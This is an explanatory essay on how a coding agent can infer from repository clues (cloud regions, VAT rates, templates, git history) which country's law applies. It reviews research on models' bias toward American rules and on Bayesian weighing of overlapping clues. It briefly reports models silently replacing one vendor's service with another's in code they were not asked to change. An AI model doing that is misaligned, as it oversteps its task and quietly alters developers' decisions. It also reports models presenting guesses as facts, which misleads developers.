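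Staging sites are often in a cheaper region than the live site. AWS's *COST07-BP02 Choose Regions based on cost* gives the example of a team whose default region is Sydney but which can save money by running its development and test machines in us-east-1 (Virginia), if no data rules forbid it. Its repository would then contain both regions, and an agent that picked the more frequent one could easily choose Virginia. File names such as staging.tfvars help the agent tell which region belongs to the staging site. The agent should also check whether the staging site uses copies of real customer records, because the rules on storing personal data would apply to those copies too.

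When software is meant for other people to install, the region in its environment template is the developers' suggestion, and each administrator can replace it. The region may not refer to an AWS data centre. Some administrators use MinIO, a program that imitates Amazon's storage service on their own machines. The standard AWS libraries still require a region, so an administrator may enter us-east-1 for a server in Lyon. Companies can also install AWS Outposts, Amazon hardware in the customer's own building that works with the same tools as the AWS regions.

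### When a team forbids other regions

The clue is much stronger if the team has written a rule against using other regions. In Terraform, a validation block can do this:

```
variable "aws_region" {
  type = string
  validation {
    condition     = contains(["eu-central-1", "eu-west-1"], var.aws_region)
    error_message = "Customer data must stay in the EU."
  }
}
```

If someone tries to deploy the shop to Virginia, Terraform stops with the error message. Larger companies can apply a similar rule to all their AWS accounts with a service control policy that blocks requests to regions outside a list. A central team often keeps these policies in its own repository, so their absence from the shop's code is only weak evidence that none applies.

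Every AWS project has to choose a region, so an agent would expect to find one whether or not anybody thought about the law. Forbidding the other regions is optional, and a team that does it gives up cheaper machines, some new features and distant places for backups. A team is unlikely to do that without a reason, and a common one is a law or contract that restricts where the data can be kept.

Security is another common reason. If the shop uses only Frankfurt, blocking every other region prevents a thief with a stolen password from starting machines where nobody is looking. It also prevents the accident Vogel describes, in which beginners forget machines they started in several regions and keep paying for them. The list of permitted regions can help the agent tell these reasons apart. Frankfurt and Ireland together suggest a rule about the EU, particularly if the backups have to stay there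 too. A list with Frankfurt and Ohio probably has nothing to do with keeping data in Europe. The reason may also appear in the commit message or error message.

The model names used in AI features can contain a similar restriction. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, a model's name can start with a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, which controls where AWS may process the request. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends the global option to save money when there are no restrictions on the data's location, and a prefix for one part of the world when a regulation requires the data to stay there. If the shop's discount engine uses `eu.` for a model that also has a global option, someone may have had European data rules in mind. If AWS doesn't offer that model globally, the prefix is weaker evidence because the team had less choice.

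### Sovereign and government clouds

Some clouds exist largely because of legal or political demands about who controls the data. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 and keeps it separate from its ordinary regions. An agent can recognise it by addresses ending in amazonaws.eu and the region code eusc-de-east-1. A team can't end up there by default, because it needs a separate account, and AWS warns that services may differ from those elsewhere. A repository that targets this cloud is therefore strong evidence that someone wanted European control over the data.

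Netcraft's *Amazon Web Services growth unrelenting* (2013) explained that AWS's GovCloud, with codes such as us-gov-west-1, is for sensitive software that must comply with US regulations. A GovCloud code in a repository suggests that the software is run by an American government agency or a company that works for one. The Chinese regions, whose codes begin with cn-, need separate accounts, and AWS's *Choosing a Region* refers readers to another guide for how they differ. Public websites hosted in mainland China must also be registered with the Chinese authorities. Few companies would do all this unless they had users in China, so these codes are better evidence of where users are than most region codes.

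### Data in one country, users in another

Most restrictions on regions show only where the data is stored. Suppose the Delaware company signs a contract with a German shoe manufacturer that requires all order records to stay in the EU. The company might forbid every region outside Europe and keep its American customers' orders in Frankfurt too. An agent that treated the restriction as evidence of where the customers are would miss the American customers and the possible New York pricing notice.

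Separate data stores for each country are better evidence of who the users are. If the shop sends German orders to Frankfurt, Indian orders to Mumbai and American orders to Ohio, its developers expected customers in all three countries. The program must also decide which country each customer belongs to, perhaps from the delivery address or the account settings. The agent should find and read the code that does this, because the discount feature may be able to use the same test to decide which customers see a notice.

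Even here, the agent has to check whose country the program uses. In business software, the buyer often chooses one region for all its staff. If a Munich manufacturer selected Frankfurt, the records of its workers in Ohio and Bangalore would be stored in Germany.

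## How well language models infer a jurisdiction

The model behind the agent may be biased towards one country before it reads the shoe shop's files, even if those files contain good evidence of where the customers are. Researchers have measured this bias by asking language models questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming one.

### Legal questions that name no country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested seven models with 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Personal data protection rules". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four of the models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat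 and two Qwen models).

Every model answered each prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no added instructions, with instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with the instruction "Give only one answer". An annotator who read both languages labelled all 2,520 answers by hand without knowing which model had written them. The labels recorded whether an answer used one country's rules, compared several countries or stayed general. A second person labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first annotator on 83.3% of them.

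Wang and Suresh report most results separately for the American and Chinese models. Combining the two groups gives these shares of answers:

| Instruction | English prompt, US rules | English prompt, general or several countries | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, general or several countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
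| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

In English, the models mostly didn't pick a country unless they were told to give one answer. With that instruction, the share of answers using American rules tripled, and most of the rest used the rules of some other single place, such as the UK or India. In Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules regardless of the instructions.

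The same pattern appeared in all seven models, and the language of the prompt mattered far more than where the model's developer was based. American models used US rules in fewer than 1% of their answers to Chinese prompts, and Chinese models used Chinese rules in about 3% of their answers to English ones. The models differed in degree, with GPT-5.4 using US rules for 25% of English prompts across the three conditions, compared with 54% for Gemini 3 Flash.

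This matters for coding agents because programmers in many countries write code, comments and requests in English. If the Munich firm's developer types "add personalised discounts", the model may be more likely to apply American law, even though writing in English is no evidence of American customers. Similarly, a Chinese-speaking developer in Ohio could get advice on Chinese law for a shop that sells only to Americans.

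Writing code may also have the same effect as the one-answer instruction. In a chat, a model can explain that tax rates vary and list a few, but a function that calculates tax needs a specific rate. An agent can avoid committing to a country by reading the rate from a setting that the developer fills in. If it writes a number into the code instead, it has chosen a country, or at least narrowed the choice to a few. It is not known whether agents favour the United States as often in code as these models did in prose.

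The prompts were short noun phrases with no files attached, so the audit shows what models do with almost no evidence. An agent that finds German delivery addresses has much more evidence than that. Wang and Suresh also tested only two languages, and they can't separate the effect of language from the effects of the translated wording or of hidden instructions that a model's provider may add. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script itself was evidence of the place.

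### American answers in other languages

The audit leaves open whether models drift towards American rules in languages other than Chinese, such as the German of the shop's text. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages, including German. The questions covered facts such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the end of the tax year. Human annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages.

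The American answer is sometimes also the right local answer, so a simple count would exaggerate the problem. For each of the 11 languages other than English, Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore calculated:

US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share of correct local answers that happen to match it

The first figure averaged 50% across the models and the second 26%, a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

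In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that was correct in the United States and in some places where the language is spoken, but not in others. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number replied 911, which works in Mexico but isn't Spain's number. In 6.5% of responses, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

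These results are compatible with the audit, in which answers to Chinese prompts almost never listed American rules alone. Wang and Suresh would have labelled an answer that listed both Korean and American rules as covering several countries, while Mor-Lan and colleagues would have counted it towards US bias. The agent advising the shoe shop is therefore more likely to add an unnecessary American section than to ignore Germany.

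Most of the models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned models listed more answers per question than the untuned versions and included the American answer more often. A developer who gets a list of countries from an agent should therefore ask which clue led to each one, since the United States may be listed only because the model tends to include it.

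Where several countries share a language, the models' answers skewed towards the more populous ones. In French, answers for France appeared more often than Mor-Lan and colleagues' baseline predicted, and answers for Haiti and Mali less often. In Spanish, Mexico and Argentina were also overrepresented, and Honduras and Bolivia underrepresented. They call this a bias because their baseline gives each place similar weight whatever its population. An agent can still use the more populous country as a first guess for one unknown customer, as long as it doesn't report the guess as a finding.

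The study has some limits as a guide to legal work. Many of its questions are about subjects other than law, such as currencies and grammar, and another language model did most of the scoring. That model agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample of 80.

### A test for American framing

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, used English questions that people had actually put to chatbots, and their test for American framing can be adapted to review an agent's work. It has three steps:

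1. Look for explicit signs of a country in the question. Naming a US state counts, as does mentioning an American programme such as Medicare or a British one such as the NHS. Dollars count only if the context suggests US dollars. Without such a sign, the country is unknown.
2. Look for American defaults in the answer, such as the Internal Revenue Service as the tax authority, or employment "at will" as the normal rule.
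3. Fail the answer if the country is unknown and it presents those defaults as if they applied everywhere. Pass it if it clearly labels them as American or tells the user to check local rules.

For example, when somebody asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, a model replied with a list of US federal agencies. In the shoe shop example, an agent would fail if it found only Germany and Austria on the delivery list but told the developer to follow the US Federal Trade Commission's advice on pricing.

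Ceron and colleagues tested three commercial models with and without web search. Each range below covers factual questions and questions that call for judgement:

| Model | Failed without search | Failed with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0–4.9% | 8.0–10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.4–14.2% | 9.1–9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5–10.6% | 20.6–21.0% |

The average failure rate rose from 9.1% without search to 13.1% with it, and search significantly helped only the Gemini model. The researchers didn't establish why, but one possible reason is that English searches that name no country return many American pages. An agent that looks up "personalised pricing notice law" should therefore add a country to the query, and search separately for each country that fits the clues.

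The failure rates are lower than the audit's 74.5%, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the questions, such as those about nutrition, have the same answer everywhere and count as passes automatically. An American answer also passes if it is clearly labeled. The share of country-dependent questions that a model answered from an American viewpoint could therefore be much higher than its failure rate.

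The test is also hard to apply consistently. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers, and their agreement on American framing was low even after discussion (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They checked the automated judge on only 31 examples of this problem. Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little, and two people reviewing the same agent may disagree about whether it assumed an American setting.

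### Knowing the place but not the law

Even if the agent correctly concludes that the shop sells in Austria, it still has to get Austrian law right, and a model's knowledge of the law varies by jurisdiction.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 problems that people had posted to a legal advice forum on Reddit and removed the signs of where the writers lived. They then told three models that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and checked the summaries:

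| Place named in the prompt | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The major errors matter more for a developer, since the minor ones included citing the subsection next to the right one. The models invented a whole statute in only 0.5% of cases. Usually the statute was real, but the provision didn't exist or the summary didn't match it. An agent that only checks whether a statute exists would miss nearly all these errors.

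Error rates also varied within Australia. When the models cited the Fair Work Act, which covers employment nationally, 39% of the citations or summaries were wrong. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and got the citation or summary wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data contains less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, though they couldn't examine the data to check. If they are right, an agent should be more careful with its memory of Austrian law than of Californian law.

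The three models date from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so these percentages shouldn't be used as error rates for current agents. In newer work, Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" and found that naming the place didn't remove the bias towards American answers. Among models that answered more than 70% of questions correctly, the more accurate ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the American answer. A wrong answer from a strong model may therefore look plausible to an American reviewer.

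Curran and colleagues also asked each question ten times. The more often a model repeated the same answer word for word, the less likely it was to be wrong, so an agent could treat varying answers as a simple warning sign. But repetition is a poor check on which country's law applies, because a model that always assumes the United States will do so all ten times. The agent should check the text of the law in the current statute and return to the clues in the repository to determine the country.

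### What models put into code

Coding agents write settings as well as read them, so a model's defaults can also end up in the repository. The two most relevant studies show what models choose when the user doesn't specify, though neither covered cloud regions.

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied which companies' services appear in code that models write. They gave seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of software, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. More than 30% of the cloud-hosting samples used Amazon's services and 2% used Microsoft's Azure. A market report they cite gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, so the models used Azure far less than customers did.

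If a model set up a project, the result gives an agent reason to doubt that a person chose Amazon. It doesn't show which region a model would write. Models may well have learned to default to us-east-1 from tutorials, but that is a guess until someone counts how often they write it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models existing code to debug, translate into another programming language or extend. On average, the models switched the code from one company's service to another's in 2% of responses, without being asked. This happened mostly in debugging and translation, and in only 0.3% of responses when adding a function. An agent could therefore remove a clue as well as create one. If the shop checked addresses with an Austrian company's service and an agent replaced it with Google's while fixing a bug, the next agent would have one less sign of Austrian customers.

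Telling the model to keep the named service made replacements much rarer, though it didn't stop them. The seven models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may replace services less often or favour other companies.

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models, in English, for the economic output per person of 148 countries without specifying a currency. The models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time.

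This result is limited evidence about online shops, because economists normally compare countries in dollars and the models were following that practice. In the same study, the models always gave distances between German cities in kilometres, and they used miles for 73% of distances between American cities. So they could adapt to a place when the question named one. A model might write euros without being told to in a repository full of German text, and dollars in an empty one, but the study included no coding tasks that would test this.

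### When a later agent reads a model's defaults

The settings a model writes can mislead the next agent. Suppose that when the shop's developer started the project, she asked an agent to set up hosting and draft terms of service but didn't mention a country. The agent wrote us-east-1 in the Terraform file and put the terms under Delaware law. She tested the site, found that it worked, and committed everything under her own name.

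Six months later, another agent adds the discount feature. It finds an American region and American terms in a commit with a human author. One model wrote both in a single session, and the operator decided neither, but the second agent takes them as two decisions by the operator. If it runs on the same model, it may accept them more readily because it would have written the same things.

The developer's approval is a weaker check than it seems. In a small study by Zhang and colleagues, 87% of participants did not directly notice that a model had replaced a service in their code, and accepted the result. A model's choice of region is even easier to overlook, because the shop works whether it is hosted in Virginia or Frankfurt.

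Even a reasonable first guess can mislead later agents. If a person adds only a German language file to a shop's repository, an agent might fill in a 19% VAT rate, the Berlin time zone and an Impressum template. The next agent then finds four clues that point to Germany, but the first agent inferred three of them from the language file. If the customers are in Austria, all four clues point to the wrong country, and the shop charges the wrong tax.

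Some coding agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author, which makes their work easy to spot. Other signs are weaker, such as a single commit that creates dozens of finished files, or a planning document left by an agent. A developer can paste code from a chatbot without leaving a trace, so a commit with none of these signs may still contain a model's defaults.

It is often easier to look for evidence that a model couldn't have supplied by itself, such as a genuine company number or an active merchant account, than to work out who wrote a setting. A later correction also helps. If somebody changed the region from us-east-1 to eu-central-1 and wrote "most orders come from Austria", it hardly matters who typed the original setting. Even an agent's commit can record a human decision if its message or linked task shows that the developer asked for Austria.

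An agent can mark its guesses so that later agents don't mistake them for facts. A comment beside the tax rate could read "19% assumed from the German language file; market not confirmed". The next agent would know where the number came from and what to check. A comment that read "German customers pay 19%" would be worse than no comment, because it would present a guess as fact.

### Testing an agent on a repository

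None of these studies tests whether a model can work out from a repository where the software is used. The 2025 Android compliance benchmark uses code, but it specifies which statute to apply. No published benchmark appears to withhold both the country and the law and then check which law a coding agent picks.

Anyone who relies on an agent can run a small version of that test with three copies of the shoe shop's repository. The first two differ only in the delivery list, which covers Germany and Austria in the first and all 50 US states in the second. The third has no delivery list and no other clues about customers. The agent gets the discount task in each copy, with no mention of a country or a law. It should raise the German and Austrian rules in the first copy and the New York notice in the second. In the third, it should report that the files don't show where the customers are.

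The next step is to change details that shouldn't affect the answer. If the agent's legal advice changes when the developer writes the request in German instead of English, the agent is probably treating the language of the request as a clue about the customers. Moving the servers from Virginia to Frankfurt shouldn't change which pricing notice the agent recommends either. Each version needs several runs, since an agent can give different answers to the same request.

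The test should also check the finished code, because an agent may identify the right country in its report and still leave the notice out of the checkout. Claude Code sometimes skipped the audit log in a similar way in Dillon and Varanasi's test. Researchers have also studied whether models ask for missing information, but a model that asks good questions may still be unable to infer the jurisdiction from the files when no developer is there to answer.

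## Weighing the clues together

Before combining the shoe shop's six clues, the agent should replace "which country is this for?" with a separate yes-or-no question for each jurisdiction whose rules might matter, such as "does the discount feature reach customers in Germany?" It could reasonably put Germany at 80%, Austria at 60% and New York at 30%. These probabilities can add up to more than 100% because one shop can sell in all three places. If the shop is an unopened template, all three can be close to zero.

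A shop that delivers to Austria is probably more likely to deliver to Germany too, but an agent that forces its percentages to add up to 100% will treat every sign of Austrian customers as evidence against German ones.

### The odds calculation

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

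posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2 × ...

The prior odds are the agent's odds before it considers the clues, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. A clue's likelihood ratio is its frequency in shops with German customers divided by its frequency in shops without them. A clue with a ratio above 1 raises the odds of German customers, and a clue with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

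Suppose 60% of shops with German customers charge 19% VAT on euro prices, and 2% of other shops do. The ratio is 60 ÷ 2 = 30. These and all the other numbers for the shop in this section are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Clue | Invented ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19% VAT with euro prices | 30 | Few shops without German customers combine the two |
| German language file | 4 | Many shops without German customers have one too |
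| us-east-1 | 0.9 | Common everywhere, perhaps slightly less so in shops that serve Europe |
| .com domain | 1 | Equally common in both groups |
| Terms under Delaware law | 1 | Concern the operator, and businesses often copy them |

If the prior probability is 10%, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 30 × 4 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 12. Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the clues are independent given the hypothesis. Among shops with German customers, having one clue must make a shop no more or less likely to have another, and the same must be true among shops without German customers.

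### Clues that share a cause

The German file and the VAT rate don't meet that condition, because a decision to sell in Germany produces both. Once the agent has counted the VAT rate, it should count only what the file adds. Suppose that among shops with 19% VAT and euro prices, 90% of those with German customers have a German file, and 60% of those without German customers also have one. The file's ratio is then 1.5 instead of 4, and the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

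Now suppose the agent searches the project's history and finds that the German file, the euro setting and the VAT rate all arrived in one commit, copied from a shop template. Their combined weight then depends only on how much more often shops with German customers start from that template than other shops do. If most merchants buy it for its design, perhaps 3% of shops with German customers use it and 2% of the others do. The joint ratio of the file and the VAT rate would then be only 1.5.

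| What the agent assumes | All ratios multiplied | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clues are independent | 108 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The file and the VAT rate partly overlap | 40.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Both came from one template | 1.35 | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |

The repository contains the same six clues in every row, so where the clues came from can matter more than how many there are. If the template had also supplied an Impressum page, the agent's estimate would still have been about 13%. The agent started at 10%, so it has learned almost nothing about whether the shop has German customers, and the low estimate isn't evidence that the shop has none.

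The prosecutor in *People v. Collins*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1968, ignored overlaps of this kind. Witnesses to a robbery had described a woman with a blonde ponytail and a man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor proposed a probability for each of six characteristics, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a moustache, and multiplied them to get a one in 12 million chance that a couple would match. The court reversed the conviction because the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. Many men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying the probabilities for both makes a match seem rarer than it is.

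The court also pointed out that a rare combination doesn't prove guilt. Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million were right, there was over a 40% chance that at least one other couple matched. Similarly, if 2% of shops without German customers have the VAT clue, and the prior probability that this shop has German customers is 10%, then given the VAT clue alone, the chance that it has none is 23%, not 2%.

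Forensic statisticians handle such overlaps with Bayesian networks. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes these as diagrams whose arrows connect hypotheses and pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For the shop, one arrow would run from "has German customers" to "uses the German template", and others would run from the template to the file, the currency and the tax rate. Even a rough sketch helps the agent see which clues share a cause.

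### How much to discount related clues

Clues that are only partly related still deserve some extra credit. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much in an artificial test. A source makes three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Dependence is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. When all three reports agree, they are worth this much:

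| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (complete) | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once, a common remedy, can make its answers worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they discarded real evidence when the reports were independent, and their answers got worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave related reports too much weight, and the instruction helped it when dependence was high. Likewise, an agent shouldn't automatically count each commit as one clue, because a developer may put two separate decisions into one commit. Shao and colleagues also told the models how dependent the reports were, but an agent has to estimate this from a repository's history.

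A model may recognise that two pieces of evidence share an origin and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on reports of clinical trials in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In three sets of reports, the model identified which new report came from a separate trial in all ten attempts per set. When asked in separate calls to combine the evidence, it counted a second publication from the same trial as independent support five times out of five. In two later sets, telling it to group the reports by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none, though results for other models were mixed.

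The agent can do the same by writing down the groups before it weighs the clues. For the shop, it might list the German file, euros and VAT rate under the template commit, us-east-1 under the hosting setup, and the domain and terms under unknown origin.

Clues from the same source are easiest to count twice when they look different. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether repetition makes models accept lies about invented people. Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the lies after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. A shop template is more like the differently worded reports, because it expresses one assumption about Germany as a text file, a currency and a tax rate. A note about the copies' provenance stopped Gemini Pro from accepting any lies, but made no significant difference to two smaller models.

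### Checking where a clue came from

Inherited files are common. *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) examined nearly 108 million open-source projects and found that 80% had copied at least one file from another project. The study counted only exact copies, so the true share is probably higher. Most copied files have nothing to do with location, and private repositories may differ from open-source ones, but an agent shouldn't assume that a team wrote everything in its repository.

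| Check | Where to look | What it does to the clue |
|---|---|---|
| When did somebody add the line? | The commit that introduced it | A line from the first commit is more likely to be inherited |
| Who added it? | The author's other commits | It is stronger if the same person maintains the shop's prices or delivery rules |
| Has anybody maintained it? | Later changes to the line and those around it | A change that follows a real change in tax or delivery makes it much stronger |
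| Does production code use it? | The path from the live checkout to the setting | If nothing uses it, its ratio is close to 1 |
| Did it come from a template? | The first commit, the README file and the public template | It counts together with everything else from that template |

`git blame` shows who last changed each line of a file, but that person may only have changed the spacing. The `--ignore-rev` option skips such a commit, and `-C` traces lines copied from other files in the project. Neither can trace a line to a template in a different repository.

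The first commit helps there. According to GitHub's *Creating a repository from a template*, a project made from a template starts with a single commit, while a fork (a linked copy of a project) keeps the original's entire history. If a shop's code is a fork, the person who set the VAT rate years ago may have had no connection with the current owner.

An agent can also see a single commit because its copy of the repository has only part of the history. GitHub's standard tool for loading a project into a build pipeline fetches one commit by default, so all the shop's files appear to have been added at once. The command `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` prints "true" if commits are missing, and setting `fetch-depth: 0` in the pipeline fetches them all.

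The agent should also be cautious about claims of provenance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight models give a piece of evidence, even when nothing confirms the source. A commit message that reads "tax settings checked by our German accountant" is useful, but anyone could have written it, including the template's author.

Later maintenance can make an inherited clue strong again. Suppose somebody at the shop changed the template's VAT rate from 19% to 16% for Germany's temporary cut in 2020 and back in January 2021. If this raises the joint ratio of the file and the VAT rate from 1.5 to 40, the probability rises from 13% to 80%, at least for 2021.

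### Missing clues

A missing clue also has a likelihood ratio, usually much closer to 1 than the ratio for finding it. In the invented figures, 60% of shops with German customers have the VAT clue and 2% of other shops do, so 40% and 98% lack it. The ratio for not finding it is 40 ÷ 98, or about 0.4, which cuts the odds by a little more than half, whereas finding it multiplies them by 30. This assumes the agent looked in the right place. If the shop keeps its tax rates in a database that the agent can't read, their absence from the code means very little.

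A cookie notice, which asks visitors to accept tracking files, is an imperfect sign of European users. A shop without one may have no users in the EU, but it may also be neglecting a duty to show one, setting no cookies that need consent, or loading the notice from an outside service. Van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, visited 1,500 European, American and Canadian sites from each of 18 countries and detected notices on only 40% of them.

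For most of these sites, the visitor's location made little difference to the notice. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* reports an exception for .com sites, whose notices differed between visitors inside and outside the EU. An agent that opens the shoe shop's .com site from a server in Virginia may therefore see no notice even if customers in Hamburg see one.

The agent shouldn't conclude that a law doesn't apply mainly because a feature the law requires is missing. If it did, it would overlook the shops that are breaking the law, whose developers most need to hear from it.

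### Old clues

When code for an abandoned market is still in the repository, the best evidence of the withdrawal might be a deleted line, such as the "CH" for Switzerland that somebody removed from the shoe shop's delivery list. According to Git's documentation, `git blame` doesn't show deleted lines, but the agent can find them with a "pickaxe" search, `git log -S`, which looks for commits that added or removed a given piece of text.

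Whether a clue is stale depends less on its age than on whether something has happened since that should have changed it. A tax table that still has Romania's old VAT rate of 19% is out of date, but a German rate of 19% set in January 2021 is still correct, because Germany's standard rate hasn't changed since then. Copied code is especially likely to go stale, because, as *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) notes, copying is quick but can make the code harder to maintain and update.

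### Clues that contradict each other

Suppose the delivery list includes Germany, but the checkout rejects German postcodes. If the agent gives the first clue a ratio of 30 and the second a ratio of 1/30, they cancel out and the probability returns to 10%. An empty repository would also give 10%, but here the clues conflict, so one of the agent's assumptions is probably wrong. The agent should look for the mistake before it accepts the figure.

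The two settings may belong to different deployments and both be accurate. One may be newer, and the commit history might show that the shop has just entered or left Germany. Production may use only one of them, or the postcode check may have a bug. If the agent can't tell which explanation is right, it should report both settings, because the developer may recognise the cause at once.

### Where the arithmetic fails

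Without measured frequencies for these clues, the agent has to guess the likelihood ratios. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) found that tiny changes in the underlying probabilities can drastically change a likelihood ratio. In the shop example, if 5% of shops without German customers had the VAT clue instead of 2%, the clue's ratio would fall from 30 to 12, and the 82% result to 64%. Nobody could tell 2% from 5% by intuition. A company that has several hundred shops and knows their markets could count how often each clue appears and calculate its own ratios.

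The prior is just as uncertain. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) sets out a framework that bases the prior on information separate from the evidence that the ratios cover. If the agent starts at 40% because it has noticed the German text, and then multiplies by the ratio for the German file, it counts the file twice. If it asks itself for a prior, it may repeat the habits that Wang and Suresh measured, such as assuming American rules when a request is in English.

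The agent can repeat the calculation with several priors to see how much depends on them:

| Prior | Independent clues | Partly overlapping clues | One template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 45% | 3% |
| 10% | 92% | 82% | 13% |
| 30% | 98% | 95% | 37% |

An agent that skips the arithmetic and estimates a final probability directly may do no better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' theorem more consistently, but that every model tested changed its probabilities by less than the theorem requires.

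Precise figures can also give the developer false confidence. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court of California doubted that many jurors could resist giving "disproportionate weight" to a number presented as a measure of guilt. A developer who reads "82% likely to have German customers" may well assume that the figure comes from measurement.

### A three-level scale

When the ratios are guesses, as they usually are, the agent can still use the calculation privately to find out which clue matters most. In its report, it should use a coarse scale based on the kind of evidence it found:

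| Level | What the agent found | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | At least one active clue about customers that somebody on the project chose or maintained, and that would be rare without customers there | Germany, if the owner replaced "all countries" with a delivery list of Germany and Austria |
| Possible | Clues that all come from one template or default, have an unknown origin, or contradict each other | Germany, if the file and the VAT rate came from the template |
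| No sign | Nothing specific to the place, after a search where such clues would normally be | New York, if the agent could read the delivery settings and found no American delivery |

A project may have customers in a country even when the agent finds "no sign" of them. If the agent couldn't read the delivery settings, it should report that instead of choosing a level. What to do next also depends on how serious each mistake would be. The agent should put its reason beside the level, for example "German customers: possible. The German text and 19% VAT came with the shop template, and nobody has changed them." The developer can then correct the reason as well as the conclusion.

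## Choosing whether to ask, warn, comply or carry on

The agent has now weighed the shoe shop's clues. It puts the chance of German customers at 82%, or at 13% if the German files came with a template. If the shop does have German customers, it must tell them before they order that it personalised the price. The agent can respond in four ways:

- **Carry on:** finish the discount feature without mentioning the notice.
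- **Warn:** finish the feature and leave a conditional warning.
- **Ask:** put a question to the developer and act on the answer.
- **Comply:** add the notice without waiting for an answer, and report it.

### Comparing the expected costs

Choosing between such actions by probability is older than coding agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read people's email and helped them make appointments. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

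Horvitz compared these actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but if the user wants the appointment, asking first is slower than making it. Doing nothing is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below one threshold, acting is best above a higher threshold, and asking is best in between.

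The same approach works for the shop, with costs instead of utilities and warning as a fourth action. Let p be the chance that the rule applies, L the harm if the shop misses it, and c the cost of complying. Let w be the cost of writing and reading a warning, and q the cost of a question. If the rule applies, a warning leads the developer to comply with probability h, and a question does so with probability r.

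| Action | Expected cost | With the invented values below |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | pL | 1000p |
| Warn | w + p(hc + (1 − h)L) | 2 + 424p |
| Ask | q + p(rc + (1 − r)L) | 20 + 88p |
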